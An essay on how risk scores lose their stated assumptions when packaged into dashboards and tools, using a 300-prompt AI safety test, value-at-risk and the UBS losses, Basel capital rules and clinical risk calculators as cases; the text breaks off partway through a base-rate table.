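# How safety metrics lose their assumptions when packaged into practitioner tools

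## What a risk score assumes and how assumptions get dropped

A risk score is a number that estimates how likely some harm is, or how bad it would be. Doctors use risk scores to decide who should take a statin, banks use them to decide who gets a loan, and AI developers use them to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. Most people who act on a risk score get it from a calculator, dashboard, rule, report or software function that someone else made. Packaging a metric means putting it into one of these forms so that others can use it without its makers' help.

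A risk score means what people take it to mean only if its assumptions hold. These assumptions concern the data, the population, the definition of the outcome, the form of the model and the purpose of the score. A full statement of the score would include them, along with the uncertainty around the number, but users of a packaged score usually see only the number.

American flood maps, for example, use the "100-year flood" to mark land that has a 1% chance of flooding in any one year. For a river, the data are often a few decades of readings from a gauge, and the estimate assumes that the gauge recorded the peaks correctly. The population is a set of years, and hydrologists assume that future years will follow the same distribution as the recorded ones. That assumption fails if a town paves over the fields upstream and rain runs off faster. The outcome is river water reaching the plot, so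 a cellar that fills from a backed-up storm drain does not count. The model form matters because the records are short. Hydrologists fit a curve to the yearly peaks and extend it past the largest flood on record, so the estimate depends heavily on the shape of the curve. One purpose of the map is to decide which mortgaged buildings must carry flood insurance. A family that plans to stay for 30 years needs a different figure, the chance of at least one flood in that time, which is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. The estimate is also uncertain, because fifty years of readings cannot rule out a true yearly chance of 2%.

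### A clean test of 300 prompts

Suppose a team tests an AI model by drawing 300 prompts independently from a large pool, and a reviewer finds no harmful output. How often might the model still produce harmful output?

If the true rate is p, the chance that one answer is harmless is 1 − p, and the chance that all 300 are harmless is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. When p is 1%, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049, so a model that fails on one prompt in a hundred would still pass this test with no failures about one time in twenty. A higher rate would make a clean result even less likely, so statisticians take 1% as the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. For any number of trials n, setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. Since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, p is about 3/n, which is called the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet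 occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended that surgeons use the rule, for samples above 30, to check reported complication rates of zero and their own complication-free records.

| True rate of harmful outputs | Chance that all 300 come back harmless | Harmful outputs per million prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 97% | 100 |
| 0.1% | 74% | 1,000 |
| 0.5% | 22% | 5,000 |
| 1% | 4.9% | 10,000 |
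| 2% | 0.2% | 20,000 |

The 95% describes the method, which sets its upper limit too low at most about one time in twenty. To claim a 95% probability that this particular model's rate is under 1%, the team would also need an estimate of the rate made before the test.

Now follow the result through the organisation.

1. The test record lists 300 prompts, the pool and the date, the version of the model, the reviewer's definition of harm, and 0 harmful outputs.
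2. The analyst's report gives 0 out of 300, hence at most about 1% with 95% confidence, on prompts of this kind.
3. The summary for management reads "0% harmful".
4. The dashboard shows a green square.

"0% harmful" is an accurate description of the 300 outputs, but the test result is also compatible with up to about 10,000 harmful outputs per million prompts. A manager who reads the figure as a property of the model is inferring something no one on the team claimed. The green square doesn't even show the sample size, so 300 clean prompts look the same as 300,000.

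The figure of 10,000 also depends on assumptions about the test. O'Reilly's *Case Summary* of the rule, from a business statistics textbook, lists what the rule requires: independent events, two possible outcomes and a constant probability. Suppose the team wrote 30 prompts and reworded each ten ways. If all the versions of a prompt succeed or fail together, the test amounts to 30 trials and the bound is near 10%. If instead the grader (a person, or a judge model, which is an AI model that grades another's outputs) catches only half of the harmful answers, the original bound doubles to about 2%.

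The worst case is a mismatch between the test pool and live traffic. Suppose 2% of live prompts are attempts to get around the model's safeguards, 30% of those attempts succeed, and the test pool contained no such prompts. Live traffic then produces 6,000 harmful outputs per million prompts, even if the model never fails on the kinds of prompts that were tested. The team could test another 30,000 prompts from the same pool and still find no harmful outputs.

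Showing "at most 1%" on the dashboard would be better than showing a green square, but the bound can still mislead. Robert Winkler, James Smith and Dennis Fryback warned in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (2002) that a deliberately cautious bound may mislead when used in a further calculation. Suppose a system is tested for three kinds of harm, with 300 separate prompts for each, and never fails. Adding the three 1% bounds gives 3%. But the chance of no failures across all 900 prompts is about e^(−300 × the sum of the three rates), which falls to 5% when the sum is 1%, so the added bound is three times too pessimistic. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* also criticizes compounded pessimism, as well as comparisons that mix methods. If a new tool has no failures in 300 tries and an old one has 20 in 30,000, scoring the new tool by its upper bound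 of 1% and the old one by its observed rate of 0.07% produces a gap that mostly reflects how much each has been tested.

### Material assumptions and three ways to drop them

A condition is a material assumption if its being false would change the decision based on the score. Which conditions are material depends largely on the threshold, the score at which the decision changes. If a firm will release the model as long as fewer than 5% of outputs are harmful, the difference between 0% and 1% doesn't matter, and the green square does no harm in that respect. If the limit is one in 10,000, 300 clean prompts are very weak evidence that the model meets it. The firm needs 30,000 clean prompts by the rule of three.

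People can lose a material assumption in three ways, and the 300-prompt test can illustrate each. One way is that the assumption is not passed on, meaning the makers stated it but the user never received it. The testers wrote in an appendix that every prompt was a single question in English, but the release manager, whose product will hold long conversations in Hindi, sees only the green square.

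An assumption is set aside when the user knows it and acts against it. The manager has read the appendix but releases the product anyway, perhaps because a rival launched last week or because earlier models behaved much the same in both languages. The second reason may be a good one. Defenders of rough numbers often have this situation in mind when they argue that practitioners understand the limits of their tools. Many people have defended value-at-risk, a figure banks use to summarize possible trading losses, in this way.

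An assumption has expired if it was true when the makers produced the metric but is no longer true. For example, the vendor might replace the model in June while the square, which dates from March, stays green.

An outsider who sees only the number and the bad outcome cannot tell which of these happened. Finding out requires evidence of what the makers wrote, what reached the user, and what the user knew at the time. The distinction matters because the fixes differ. A fuller label might help the manager who never saw the appendix, but not the one who read it. It would help with the June model only if it included a date that somebody checked.

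### Faults that look similar

Sometimes the makers of a score never notice one of its assumptions. Suppose the 300 prompts had circulated online for a year and the model had learned good answers to them in training, but nobody on the team suspected it. The team would never have stated the assumption that the prompts were new to the model, so nobody could have dropped it later. Better labelling would not have helped, because the team could not pass on what it did not know. Fraud is a separate case, such as when a tester deletes three harmful outputs before counting.

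A coding error produces a different number from the one the makers meant to compute. For example, a script might count blank replies from a crashed server as harmless. But coding errors can be hard to separate from dropped assumptions. On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud missile killed 28 American soldiers in a warehouse at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, after the radar system of a Patriot air defence battery failed to track it. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie recounts in *Knowing Machines* (1996) that investigators suspected an error of 0.0001% in how the software represented time, which hardly matters over a few hours. The US General Accounting Office, which examined the failure for Congress in 1992, found that the battery had been running for more than 100 hours, long enough for the clock to drift by about a third of a second. Days before the attack, the Army had warned Patriot crews about "very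 long" running times without telling them how long that was. The rounding was a software fault, but the limit on running time was an assumption, and the warning was too vague for crews to act on it.

Goodhart's law is harder to separate from expired assumptions because it describes one way they expire. Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once the authorities use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the best-known version, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Developers whose bonuses depend on a green square will tune the model on prompts like the 300, and the test results will then reflect live behaviour less and less. Here the assumption expires because people react to the measure, but assumptions also expire when nobody is trying to improve the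 score, for instance because customers start asking about a new drug.

### Why the qualifiers go missing

Even a sentence as short as "at most about 1%, on prompts of this kind" can lose its qualifiers in two handovers. Several scholars, most of them not writing about AI, have offered explanations for this kind of loss, and they identify different causes.

The oldest of these accounts is in *Organizations* (1958), where James March and Herbert Simon described "uncertainty absorption", in which someone draws an inference from a body of evidence and then passes on the inference in place of the evidence. The people who receive it cannot check the inference, so they have to trust whoever made it. March and Simon did not consider this misconduct. A large organisation could hardly work if every manager had to reread the raw material. But it gives influence to the person who writes the summary,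 and in the 300-prompt case that person had more say over the release than the organisation chart would suggest. March and Simon also expected the loss to come earlier and be greater where the evidence is complicated and the organisation's shared vocabulary is very limited, as it is with red, amber and green ratings. The same thing seems to happen between professions. Writing about environmental assessment, van der Sluijs (2006) treats it as a well-known problem that people who take a figure from another discipline tend to ignore its caveats.

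In *Laboratory Life* (1979), Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar attribute the loss of caveats to repeated reuse rather than to any single summary. The book draws on the two years Latour spent in the 1970s watching biochemists in Roger Guillemin's laboratory at the Salk Institute in California. It ranks scientific statements on a five-step scale, from open speculation to things so obvious to insiders that nobody says them aloud. Statements in between carry qualifiers, which Latour and Woolgar called modalities, such as who reported a result, when, and by what method. On their account, a claim becomes a fact as later writers repeat it without the modalities. Their main case was TRF, a brain hormone whose structure chemists disputed for years before other laboratories used it as an ordinary reagent. Caveats disappear as people with no reason to doubt a result reuse it, and they return when somebody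 challenges it.

MacKenzie describes VIPER, a microchip that researchers at Britain's Ministry of Defence developed in the 1980s, with a mathematical specification of how it should behave and a formal proof that the detailed design met the specification. The proof connected two descriptions of the chip, but it could not show that the specification described the right behaviour or that the manufactured silicon matched the design. *New Scientist* nevertheless wrote of "the mathematically perfect chip", and a trade weekly called it failsafe. A businessman invested much of his small firm's capital in VIPER technology. Then computer scientists in Cambridge and in Austin, Texas, disputed the claim of proof, sales fell far short of expectations, and he instructed his solicitors to sue the government. The firm failed before the case could be heard. MacKenzie regards courts as one of the places where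 dropped qualifiers resurface. Defence lawyers in drug cases, for example, can undermine routine chemical tests that no chemist disputes by exposing how much of the result rests on trust.

MacKenzie's own explanation is that people's confidence in a number depends on how close they are to its makers. For *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of missile guidance, he drew on 140 interviews with engineers, officers and defence officials. The accuracy of an intercontinental missile was a packaged number with a serious population problem, since the United States fired its test missiles from California across the Pacific, while wartime missiles would fly over the Arctic. MacKenzie found that the people who produced the accuracy figures were fairly unsure of them. The most confident were people who used the figures without producing them and were committed to the programme. The least confident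 were people hostile to the programme or attached to a rival technology, such as supporters of manned bombers. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the makers, the line dips in the middle, and MacKenzie called this dip the certainty trough. By this pattern, the release manager should be the person most sure of the green square, and the tester and the competitor's engineer should both be more doubtful.

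Harry Collins and Trevor Pinch took a compatible view of the makers in *The Golem at Large*, arguing that more direct experience of a case often leaves people less sure what is right. The evidence calls for some caution. The nuclear weapons designers MacKenzie interviewed stressed how far their knowledge depended on human judgement, and he concedes that they may have had their own reasons for doing so. People far from the technology also had motives for doubt. Loukissas (2006), in *Reading Response*, an essay on the book, lists the causes that uncertainty about missile accuracy served: manned bombers, the cancellation of the MX missile, radio guidance and larger warheads. A reading-group post, *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007), concludes that the horizontal axis mixes familiarity with political allegiance, which seems right. In *The Certainty Trough*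 (1998), MacKenzie presented the curve as schematic, and his firmest claim there is only that confidence does not rise or fall in a straight line with closeness to a technology.

A more damaging objection came from Myanna Lahsen, who observed and interviewed climate modellers and the atmospheric scientists around them. Her 2005 study disputes that the makers and users of climate models can be clearly separated, because many groups build the components and the builders also use the results. It also disputes that makers are always the best judges of their models, having found that modellers were sometimes less able than some users to see the shortcomings. An essay from the Society for Cultural Anthropology's *A Journey into Model Land* reports that even people who work closely with climate models recognise that the models are likely to be wrong. This is compatible with Lahsen's finding, because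 admitting that a model is wrong somewhere is much easier than knowing where. If Lahsen is right, a complete record of the makers' beliefs would still leave out assumptions that an experienced user could have named, so asking only the people who built a doubtful score is not enough to fix it.

Theodore Porter's *Trust in Numbers* (1995) argues that experts fall back on strict quantitative rules when outsiders distrust them and have the power to interfere. His best-known case is the US Army Corps of Engineers, whose cost-benefit methods for dams and waterways became stricter under attack from railways, electric utilities and rival agencies. British actuaries, by contrast, told a parliamentary committee in 1853 that no fixed rule could replace their judgement, and they had enough standing to hold that position. On Porter's account, a risk score loses its qualifiers because its audience wants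 them removed. Sceptical outsiders ask for a number so that they don't have to depend on the expert's discretion, and every qualifier, such as "on prompts of this kind", brings that discretion back. The account predicts that the weakest makers will produce the numbers with the fewest qualifiers, and that regulators and customers will resist attempts to restore the caveats.

Tool makers may also drop statements of uncertainty because they fear losing credibility, but that fear looks exaggerated. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) summarises experiments by van der Bles and colleagues in which stating the uncertainty of a fact or number lowered trust only slightly, and mostly when it was stated in words rather than as a numeric range.

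### The objection that every message leaves something out

Omitting an assumption is a fault only when the assumption is material, meaning that knowing it would have changed what the reader did. A forecast of a 30% chance of rain omits the grid size of the weather model, which people don't need in order to plan their day. A full list of conditions for even the 300-prompt test would run to many pages, and a manager who had to read them might go back to guessing, which would be worse than relying on the green square.

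The available evidence suggests that readers don't supply missing caveats for themselves, though it comes from chatbot answers and not from risk scores. In an experiment by Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues, reported in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people decided whether to rely on an AI system's answer or look the matter up. They relied on emphatically confident answers nearly 90% of the time and looked the matter up about 90% of the time when the answer was hedged. They relied on plain answers, which had no marker of confidence or doubt, at nearly the same rate as emphatic ones. So people seem to read the absence of a qualifier as confidence. When the system's hedges were well matched to its accuracy, most participants learned to use them almost perfectly after about 20 rounds of feedback, but someone watching a dashboard for rare harms may wait years for the equivalent of one round.

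The materiality test does not determine what a score's makers should write down. Whether an assumption is material depends on the decision, and people use a packaged score for decisions its makers never hear about. The testers who noted "English only" had one product and one colleague in mind. Once their result is packaged as a function that thousands of strangers can call, someone other than the testers has to compare its conditions with each new use.

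## Value-at-risk and what a summary number leaves out

Value-at-risk (VaR) is an estimate of how much a set of investments could lose over a short period. In the late 1980s, analysts at large financial firms began producing it for their managers, who used it to keep track of the firms' own traders. By 1996, international regulators had agreed to let banks use it to calculate how much capital they must hold against trading losses. Within about ten years of firms adopting it, VaR was part of banking rules in many countries.

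The 99% one-day VaR of a portfolio is the loss that the portfolio should exceed on only 1% of days. Formally, if L is the loss over the period, the 99% VaR is the smallest x for which the probability that L exceeds x is at most 1%. VaR is therefore a quantile of the loss distribution. Like the 100-year flood, it marks where rare events begin but doesn't show how severe they can get.

A manager who relies on a value-at-risk figure assumes four things: the calculation includes every position, the past data resemble the days ahead, losses follow the distribution the analyst chose (often the normal distribution), and the bank can sell or hedge its positions within the period the figure covers. If a bank needs two months to exit its positions, a one-day figure leaves out the losses it could take over the rest of that time.

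### A $100 million portfolio

Suppose a bank holds a $100 million portfolio with a daily volatility of 1%, so its daily gains and losses have a standard deviation of $1 million. If these follow a normal distribution centred on zero, losses exceed 2.33 standard deviations on 1% of days, and the 99% one-day VaR is about $2.3 million. The bank should then lose more than that on two or three of the year's 250 trading days.

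If volatility doubles, the correct VaR also doubles, to about $4.7 million. But analysts estimate volatility from past prices, so a bank may keep reporting $2.3 million. If it does, it will lose more than that on 12% of days.

| Daily volatility | Correct 99% one-day VaR | Chance of losing more than $2.3 million in a day | Such days per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $2.3 million | 1% | 2.5 |
| 1.5% | $3.5 million | 6% | 15 |
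| 2% | $4.7 million | 12% | 31 |
| 3% | $7.0 million | 22% | 55 |

The value-at-risk estimate eventually catches up. Twenty trading days after volatility doubles, an analyst who weights the last 250 days equally will report about $2.6 million. An analyst who gives each day 6% less weight than the day after it will report about $4.1 million, but this estimate will also jump around in ordinary times.

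The choice of curve matters less at the 99% mark than further out. If daily returns have the same volatility but follow a curve with fatter tails (Student's t with four degrees of freedom), the 99% VaR rises only from $2.33 million to $2.65 million, while the loss exceeded on one day in a thousand rises from $3.1 million to $5.1 million. A bank could check its 99% VaR against its results for years without finding out that its curve was wrong for the worst days.

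A position that loses $50 million with probability 0.5% and otherwise loses nothing has a 99% VaR of zero, because the chance of any loss is below 1%. Its expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 1% of cases, is $25 million, because half of those cases lose $50 million and the other half lose nothing. A trader who sells insurance against unlikely disasters holds a similar position and collects a premium without using any of a VaR limit.

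The VaR of a portfolio can also exceed the sum of its positions' VaRs. Two independent positions of this kind have a 0.9975% chance of at least one loss, which is under 1%, so their joint VaR is zero. With a third position, the chance is 1.49% and the joint VaR rises to $50 million, but a head office that added up the VaRs of three desks with one such position each would get zero.

In *The Emperor has no Clothes*, Daníelsson (2001) argues that the version of VaR that regulators use has four problems. It doesn't measure the size of extreme losses, and the VaR of a portfolio can exceed the sum of the VaRs of its parts. Traders can manipulate it because it depends on a single point of the distribution. It also focuses on a loss that happens 2.5 times a year, which has very little to do with whether a bank goes under.

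### From a daily page to a capital rule

The best-known early VaR report was JPMorgan's. Dennis Weatherstone, who chaired the bank in the early 1990s, wanted a single page at 4:15 every afternoon showing how much the whole firm might lose over the next day. The page had little room to state assumptions, but its readers were senior colleagues of the people who computed the number and could ask them what it assumed.

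In October 1994 JPMorgan released the method for free under the name RiskMetrics. According to MSCI's *Return to RiskMetrics*, the release consisted of a fifty-page technical document and a free data set of volatilities and correlations for roughly twenty markets. JPMorgan wrote down more of the assumptions at this step than before. It explained that the method treats returns as normally distributed after adjusting for current volatility, and it discussed evidence that real returns have fatter tails. It gave the formula for weighting recent days (the 6% rule in the example above) and told readers that no analytics could replace experience and professional judgement. By the fourth edition the document had grown to almost 300 pages.

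But a risk manager could load the data into a spreadsheet without opening the document. Even the 1996 edition's definition of VaR was easy to misread. It described a "maximum potential change" in a portfolio's value, at a given probability. If the probability is left out, VaR appears to be the most the portfolio can lose, when the bank should expect to lose more than that several times a year.

The Basel Committee, a group of banking supervisors from a dozen countries, put VaR into its capital rules in January 1996. Its *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to Incorporate Market Risks* (1996) sets out the formula. A bank that uses its own model computes a 99% ten-day VaR every day, from at least a year of data. It must hold capital equal to the previous day's VaR or three times the average of the last sixty business days, whichever is higher. For the $100 million portfolio, multiplying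 the daily $2.33 million by the square root of ten gives a ten-day VaR of about $7.4 million, and three times that is about $22 million. This scaling assumes that each day's result is independent of the last.

Banks objected to the factor of three, and some argued that their models were precise enough to need no factor at all. The Committee replied that capital has to cover losses that build up over a long bad stretch. It also listed the weaknesses in the models that the factor was meant to offset:

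- prices have fatter tails than the normal distribution
- volatilities and correlations can change abruptly
- end-of-day positions miss the risks of trading during the day
- models cannot capture exceptional events well
- many models value options and other complex instruments by simplified methods

So the Committee had stated most of the assumptions that would matter eleven years later, but the capital calculation reduced them to a multiplier of three. A multiplier works tolerably well when a model's estimate of risk is somewhat too low, but it doesn't help when the estimate is zero, as it is for the trader selling disaster insurance. The Committee tried to cover part of this gap by keeping a minimum extra charge for the risks of individual bonds, such as default, because banks had given it little evidence that their models captured those risks.

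The rules also included a check for expired assumptions, which the green square in the 300-prompt example lacked. Supervisors compare each day's VaR with the bank's actual gain or loss, a procedure called backtesting. A bank with five or more losses beyond its 99% VaR in 250 days faces a higher multiplier, which reaches four at ten losses. This check is a strength of VaR, although the penalty is small next to the possible error. A bank whose volatility estimate is half what it should be needs twice the capital, but raising the multiplier from three to four adds only a third.

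### How UBS lost sight of $50 billion

Before the 2008 crisis, the Swiss bank UBS ran a desk that made collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs. The desk pooled securities backed by American mortgages and other loans and sold claims on the pool in layers. The lowest layers absorbed losses first. The top layer, called super senior, had an AAA rating and paid so little interest that the desk struggled to find outside investors and kept it. By the time the crisis began, UBS held about $50 billion of super senior CDOs.

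According to the Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008), the public summary of its investigation of UBS, staff regarded the bank's subprime positions as "VaR neutral" and therefore left them out of key internal risk reports. A cap on the positions' face value would have caught the build-up regardless of VaR, but most of the business lines had no such cap. Senior management did not grasp the extent of the bank's exposure until August 2007.

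All four of VaR's assumptions failed here. The reports omitted some positions, partly because of the AAA rating and partly because UBS showed its managers net figures. Those figures left out any hedged position, even when the hedge covered only the first 2% to 4% of losses. UBS eventually wrote down its super senior holdings by $21.7 billion, or more than 40% of the $50 billion.

The risk models also treated an AAA-rated CDO like any other AAA-rated bond. Unlike a government or corporate bond, a CDO has lower layers that absorb losses first. In a falling market, losses can wipe those layers out quickly and leave the top one exposed. The top layer is therefore similar to the $50 million example, with a small chance of a very large loss.

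UBS relied on historical statistics, and its staff had rejected harsher settings for the risk simulations as unrealistic. The CDO desk was convinced it could sell its whole $50 billion holding at short notice if it had to. That belief is hard to reconcile with the desk's reason for holding the securities.

UBS had written down about $42.8 billion by the middle of 2008. Nearly half came from an in-house investment unit, Dillon Read Capital Management, and from the unit that managed the bank's cash. The cash managers had put spare money into AAA-rated securities that they expected they could sell within a month, and UBS had to write down its liquidity reserves by $1.99 billion.

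These assumptions were mostly never passed on to UBS's senior managers. The Commission found no evidence that the risk controllers had recognised the danger and ignored it. It points out that the managers concerned bought more super senior CDOs in the second quarter of 2007, which they would hardly have done if they had expected a collapse. Some of the relevant knowledge was inside the bank. Internal auditors had told a group risk committee how CDO ratings could mislead, and the committee asked for a detailed review, which arrived only after the crisis had broken. UBS's own research analysts had been asking since early 2007 whether models could value subprime securities at all. Neither warning changed the reports that senior managers saw.

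No one was in a position to pass on other assumptions. The analysts did not expect AAA-rated securities to lose value, and according to the Commission the rating agencies had not allowed for the way CDOs default either. The Commission's conclusions warrant slight caution because it relied partly on UBS's own inquiry and had supervised the bank throughout. It also blames a chain of decisions, including cheap internal funding and ambitious growth targets, rather than VaR alone. In May 2007 the managers of the fixed-income business, which included the CDO desk, were planning for more growth and expected to need much higher VaR limits to achieve it.

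### Risk that responds to its measurement

Daníelsson's objection from six years earlier would still apply to a bank that fixed every fault the Commission found at UBS. He compares the usual risk modeller to a weather forecaster, whose forecasts don't affect the weather. But measuring financial risk can change the risk, because people buy and sell based on the measurement.

Suppose a bank's $100 million portfolio has a daily volatility of 1%, or about 16% a year, and a VaR of $2.33 million, which is exactly the bank's limit. Daníelsson reports that the volatility of some assets went from 16 to 40 during the Russian debt crisis of 1998. At 40% a year, the same portfolio's VaR is about $5.8 million, and the bank has to sell $60 million of its assets to get back under its limit. One bank can do this easily. But if many banks hold similar assets and use similar models, they all have to sell at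 once, with few buyers. Prices fall further, measured volatility rises again, and the banks have to sell more.

Risk models built on data from calm markets assume that buyers and sellers are numerous and different enough for their trades to look random. Daníelsson accepts that this assumption is fairly harmless when markets are stable, or at any time if few people use risk models. It fails when a crisis makes everyone want the same trade. Whether a bank can sell its positions within the holding period, as VaR assumes, therefore depends on how many other banks are relying on the same assumption. Daníelsson restates Goodhart's law to say that a risk model breaks down when regulators use it.

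His historical evidence is suggestive but does not settle how much of the damage regulation did. His other example is the stock market crash of 1987, when many institutions were using portfolio insurance, which required them to sell futures as prices fell. They all tried to sell together, and the futures market stopped working properly. He acknowledges that regulation played no direct part in that crash. In 2002 Philippe Jorion, a finance professor who wrote a standard textbook on VaR, pointed out that the Basel charge moves slowly because it uses a sixty-day average. If VaR rises by a factor of 2.5 and stays there, the capital charge is only 25% higher after ten business days. A trading desk's internal limit has no such delay, so the selling spiral seems a better argument against rigid VaR limits inside banks than against the capital rule.

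Daníelsson also tested the accuracy of standard models applied one at a time to shares, bonds, currencies and commodities during the 1990s. An accurate model has a violation ratio of 1, meaning that losses exceed its VaR as often as they should. The normal model's ratios at the 99% level ran from 0.37 to 2.18. Every method he tried overstated the risk of bonds and understated the risk of Microsoft shares. He adds that a skilled risk manager working on a specific problem can do much better than these off-the-shelf models, but that banks are more likely to use such models for the bank-wide totals they report.

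### The case for a rough number

A well-known argument about VaR appeared in the trade magazine *Derivatives Strategy* in 1997. Nassim Taleb, then an options trader, maintained that nobody can estimate the risk of rare events from the available data, and that a false figure is worse than none. He said that a pilot with an altimeter that sometimes fails will crash, while a pilot without one will look out of the window. He also expected traders to find and exploit whatever the measure missed, and critics could later cite JPMorgan's own 2012 trading loss as an example.

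Jorion answered that VaR was a first-order estimate and was never supposed to describe the worst case. It was necessary but not sufficient, and managers were to use it together with stress tests, position limits and judgement. Before VaR, a bank's chairman had no common unit in which to compare a currency options book with a holding of Treasury bonds. With even a rough one, the chairman can see which desk has doubled its risk since last week and ask why. On this view, a VaR that is 20% too low can still be useful if the error stays about the same every day.

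Goldman Sachs provides a good example of VaR working as a signal. Joe Nocera reported in *The New York Times* in 2009 that in December 2006 several indicators, VaR among them, suggested that something was wrong in the firm's mortgage business, which had lost money ten days in a row. Senior managers met and decided to cut back, and Goldman came through 2007 far better than UBS did. But the daily losses seem to have been at least as important as the VaR, and the managers went through the firm's positions themselves before deciding.

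Jorion's defence of value-at-risk is strong for the use he had in mind, as a daily signal to people who know what the number omits. His argument about comparing desks is weaker than it looks, because it requires the errors to be about the same on every desk. That holds for two desks trading ordinary shares, but a desk that sells disaster insurance will rank as the safest in the bank, as the desk holding UBS's super senior CDOs did.

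Taleb's claim that having no figure would be better than having VaR is harder to support. Without VaR, UBS would still have had the AAA ratings, the net reporting and the growth targets. The total face value of its mortgage holdings, a crude figure that involves no probabilities, would have been more useful to its managers than either VaR or no figure at all.

### Expected shortfall and the rules in late 2026

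After the crisis, the Basel Committee first added a second VaR, which banks had to calculate with data from a period of stress. In 2012 it proposed replacing VaR with expected shortfall, and in 2019 it completed the new standard, called the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB). Banks that use their own models now calculate the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases instead of the cut-off for the worst 1%. For a normal distribution the two are almost the same (2.34 standard deviations against 2.33), so the result for the $100 million portfolio is about $2.3 million under either measure. The $50 million position, which had a VaR of zero, has an expected shortfall of $10 million.

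Countries have been slow to adopt the standard. US regulators proposed new capital rules on 19 March 2026. The OCC (2026), which regulates national banks, presented them as more sensitive to risk and less burdensome. The law firm Orrick (2026) explains that the proposal would replace the current VaR-based measure of market risk with one based on expected shortfall. On 1 December, EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* reported that the Federal Reserve was preparing to finalise the rules. *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (Gayed, 2026) gives 10 December as the date of the vote.

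The European Union plans to apply the standard from 1 January 2027, but with a multiplier that offsets the effect on banks whose capital requirements would otherwise rise. The European Commission's *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules* describes this as three years of targeted relief, which the European Parliament and the Council had up to six months to block. Reuters' *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards* (2026) calls it a delay. Both descriptions are fair because, according to AFME, a lobby group for banks, the rules take effect but the multiplier effectively cancels the increases until 2029. The Commission's reason was competition. A&L Goodbody's *Temporary FRTB relief* notes that the Commission expected Britain and the United States to put off full application beyond the start of 2027.

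Where the standard already applies, some banks have chosen not to calculate expected shortfall for their capital requirements. Wood (2026), in *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve*, reports that Bank of Montreal and UBS both chose the standardised approach, which uses risk weights fixed by regulators. Bautzer (2026), in *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption*, writes that the temporary relief had done little to encourage the use of internal models in Europe. Risk managers interviewed by Wilkes (2026), in *FRTB revamp won't restore models to past glory, risk managers say*, expected further reforms to increase the use of internal models only slightly.

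Part of the explanation is probably that the new standard makes banks prove some of their assumptions. A bank has to show that it has enough real prices for each risk factor in its model, and that the model's daily results track the gains and losses the trading desk books. A desk that badly fails the second test loses permission to use the model. These checks are sensible but expensive, and a bank can avoid them by using the regulators' weights.

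Expected shortfall keeps most of VaR's assumptions. It still depends on past data, although banks must now calibrate it to a stressed period. It depends more on the chosen loss distribution than VaR does, because the analyst has to estimate the average size of extreme losses as well as where they begin, and the worst 2.5% of a 250-day year is only about six days. Supervisors still use VaR for backtesting, partly because expected shortfall is harder to check against results. The new rules replace the single ten-day period with periods of 10 to 120 days, depending on how hard an asset is to sell, but someone still has to set those periods before a crisis.

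Expected shortfall also covers only the positions that the bank feeds into it. If UBS had computed it in 2007 from the same AAA ratings and net figures, it would have found almost nothing to report. A separate rule in the new standard deals most directly with the UBS problem by barring banks from using their own models for securitisations such as CDOs.

Daníelsson's objection applies to expected shortfall as much as to VaR, since a limit on either measure forces banks to sell when volatility rises. The standardised approach may be somewhat safer here because its weights stay the same in a panic. But banks that all use the same table of weights will share any mistakes in it.

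## Clinical risk calculators and new populations

A clinical risk calculator uses a few facts about a patient, such as age, blood pressure and cholesterol, to estimate the chance of an event, such as a heart attack in the next ten years. Its developers fit a formula to the records of patients whose outcomes they already know. Doctors then apply the formula to patients who were almost never in that original group, often in another country and decades later. The assumption most likely to fail is therefore that the new patients resemble the original ones, and the calculator displays no warning when they don't.

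### Ranking patients and getting the percentages right

A calculator has to rank patients from lower to higher risk, an ability statisticians call discrimination. They usually measure it with the c-statistic, also called the area under the curve (AUC). The c-statistic is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who had the event scored higher than a randomly chosen patient who didn't. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

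The percentages also have to match what happens, which is called calibration. Of the patients with a predicted risk of 10%, about 10% should go on to have the event. Discrimination doesn't depend on calibration. If a programmer halved every percentage in a well-calibrated calculator, the c-statistic would stay the same, but the percentages would all be too low.

EuroSCORE, which predicts the chance of dying in hospital after heart surgery, increasingly overestimated risk as care and patients changed. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes how the score performed on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, EuroSCORE predicted an average death rate of 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By the end, it predicted 7.6% and 2.8% died, so the predicted rate had risen from about 1.4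 times the actual rate to 2.7 times. Surgery and aftercare had improved, and surgeons may have become more willing to operate on sicker patients. The c-statistic, which measures how well the score ranks patients by risk, stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline, because sicker patients were still more likely to die.

A check like this is an external validation, which tests a model on new patients from a later period or another place. An internal validation uses the population that produced the model, for instance by holding back some records. Internal validation tends to overstate a model's performance. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study of 104 cardiovascular models whose median c-statistic was 0.76 in the original data and 0.64 in outside data. About a third of that drop arose because the outside patients were more alike, which made them harder to rank by risk. Discrimination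 can therefore also worsen in a new population, but calibration is usually more vulnerable.

### What a lower base rate does

Suppose a test catches 80% of people who have a disease (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 90% of those who don't (its specificity). A specialist clinic, where 10% of patients have the disease, and a general practice, where 1% do, each test 1,000 people.

| | Specialist clinic | General practice |
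|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 100 | 10 |
| Correct positive results | 80 | 8 |
| False positive results | 90 | 99 |
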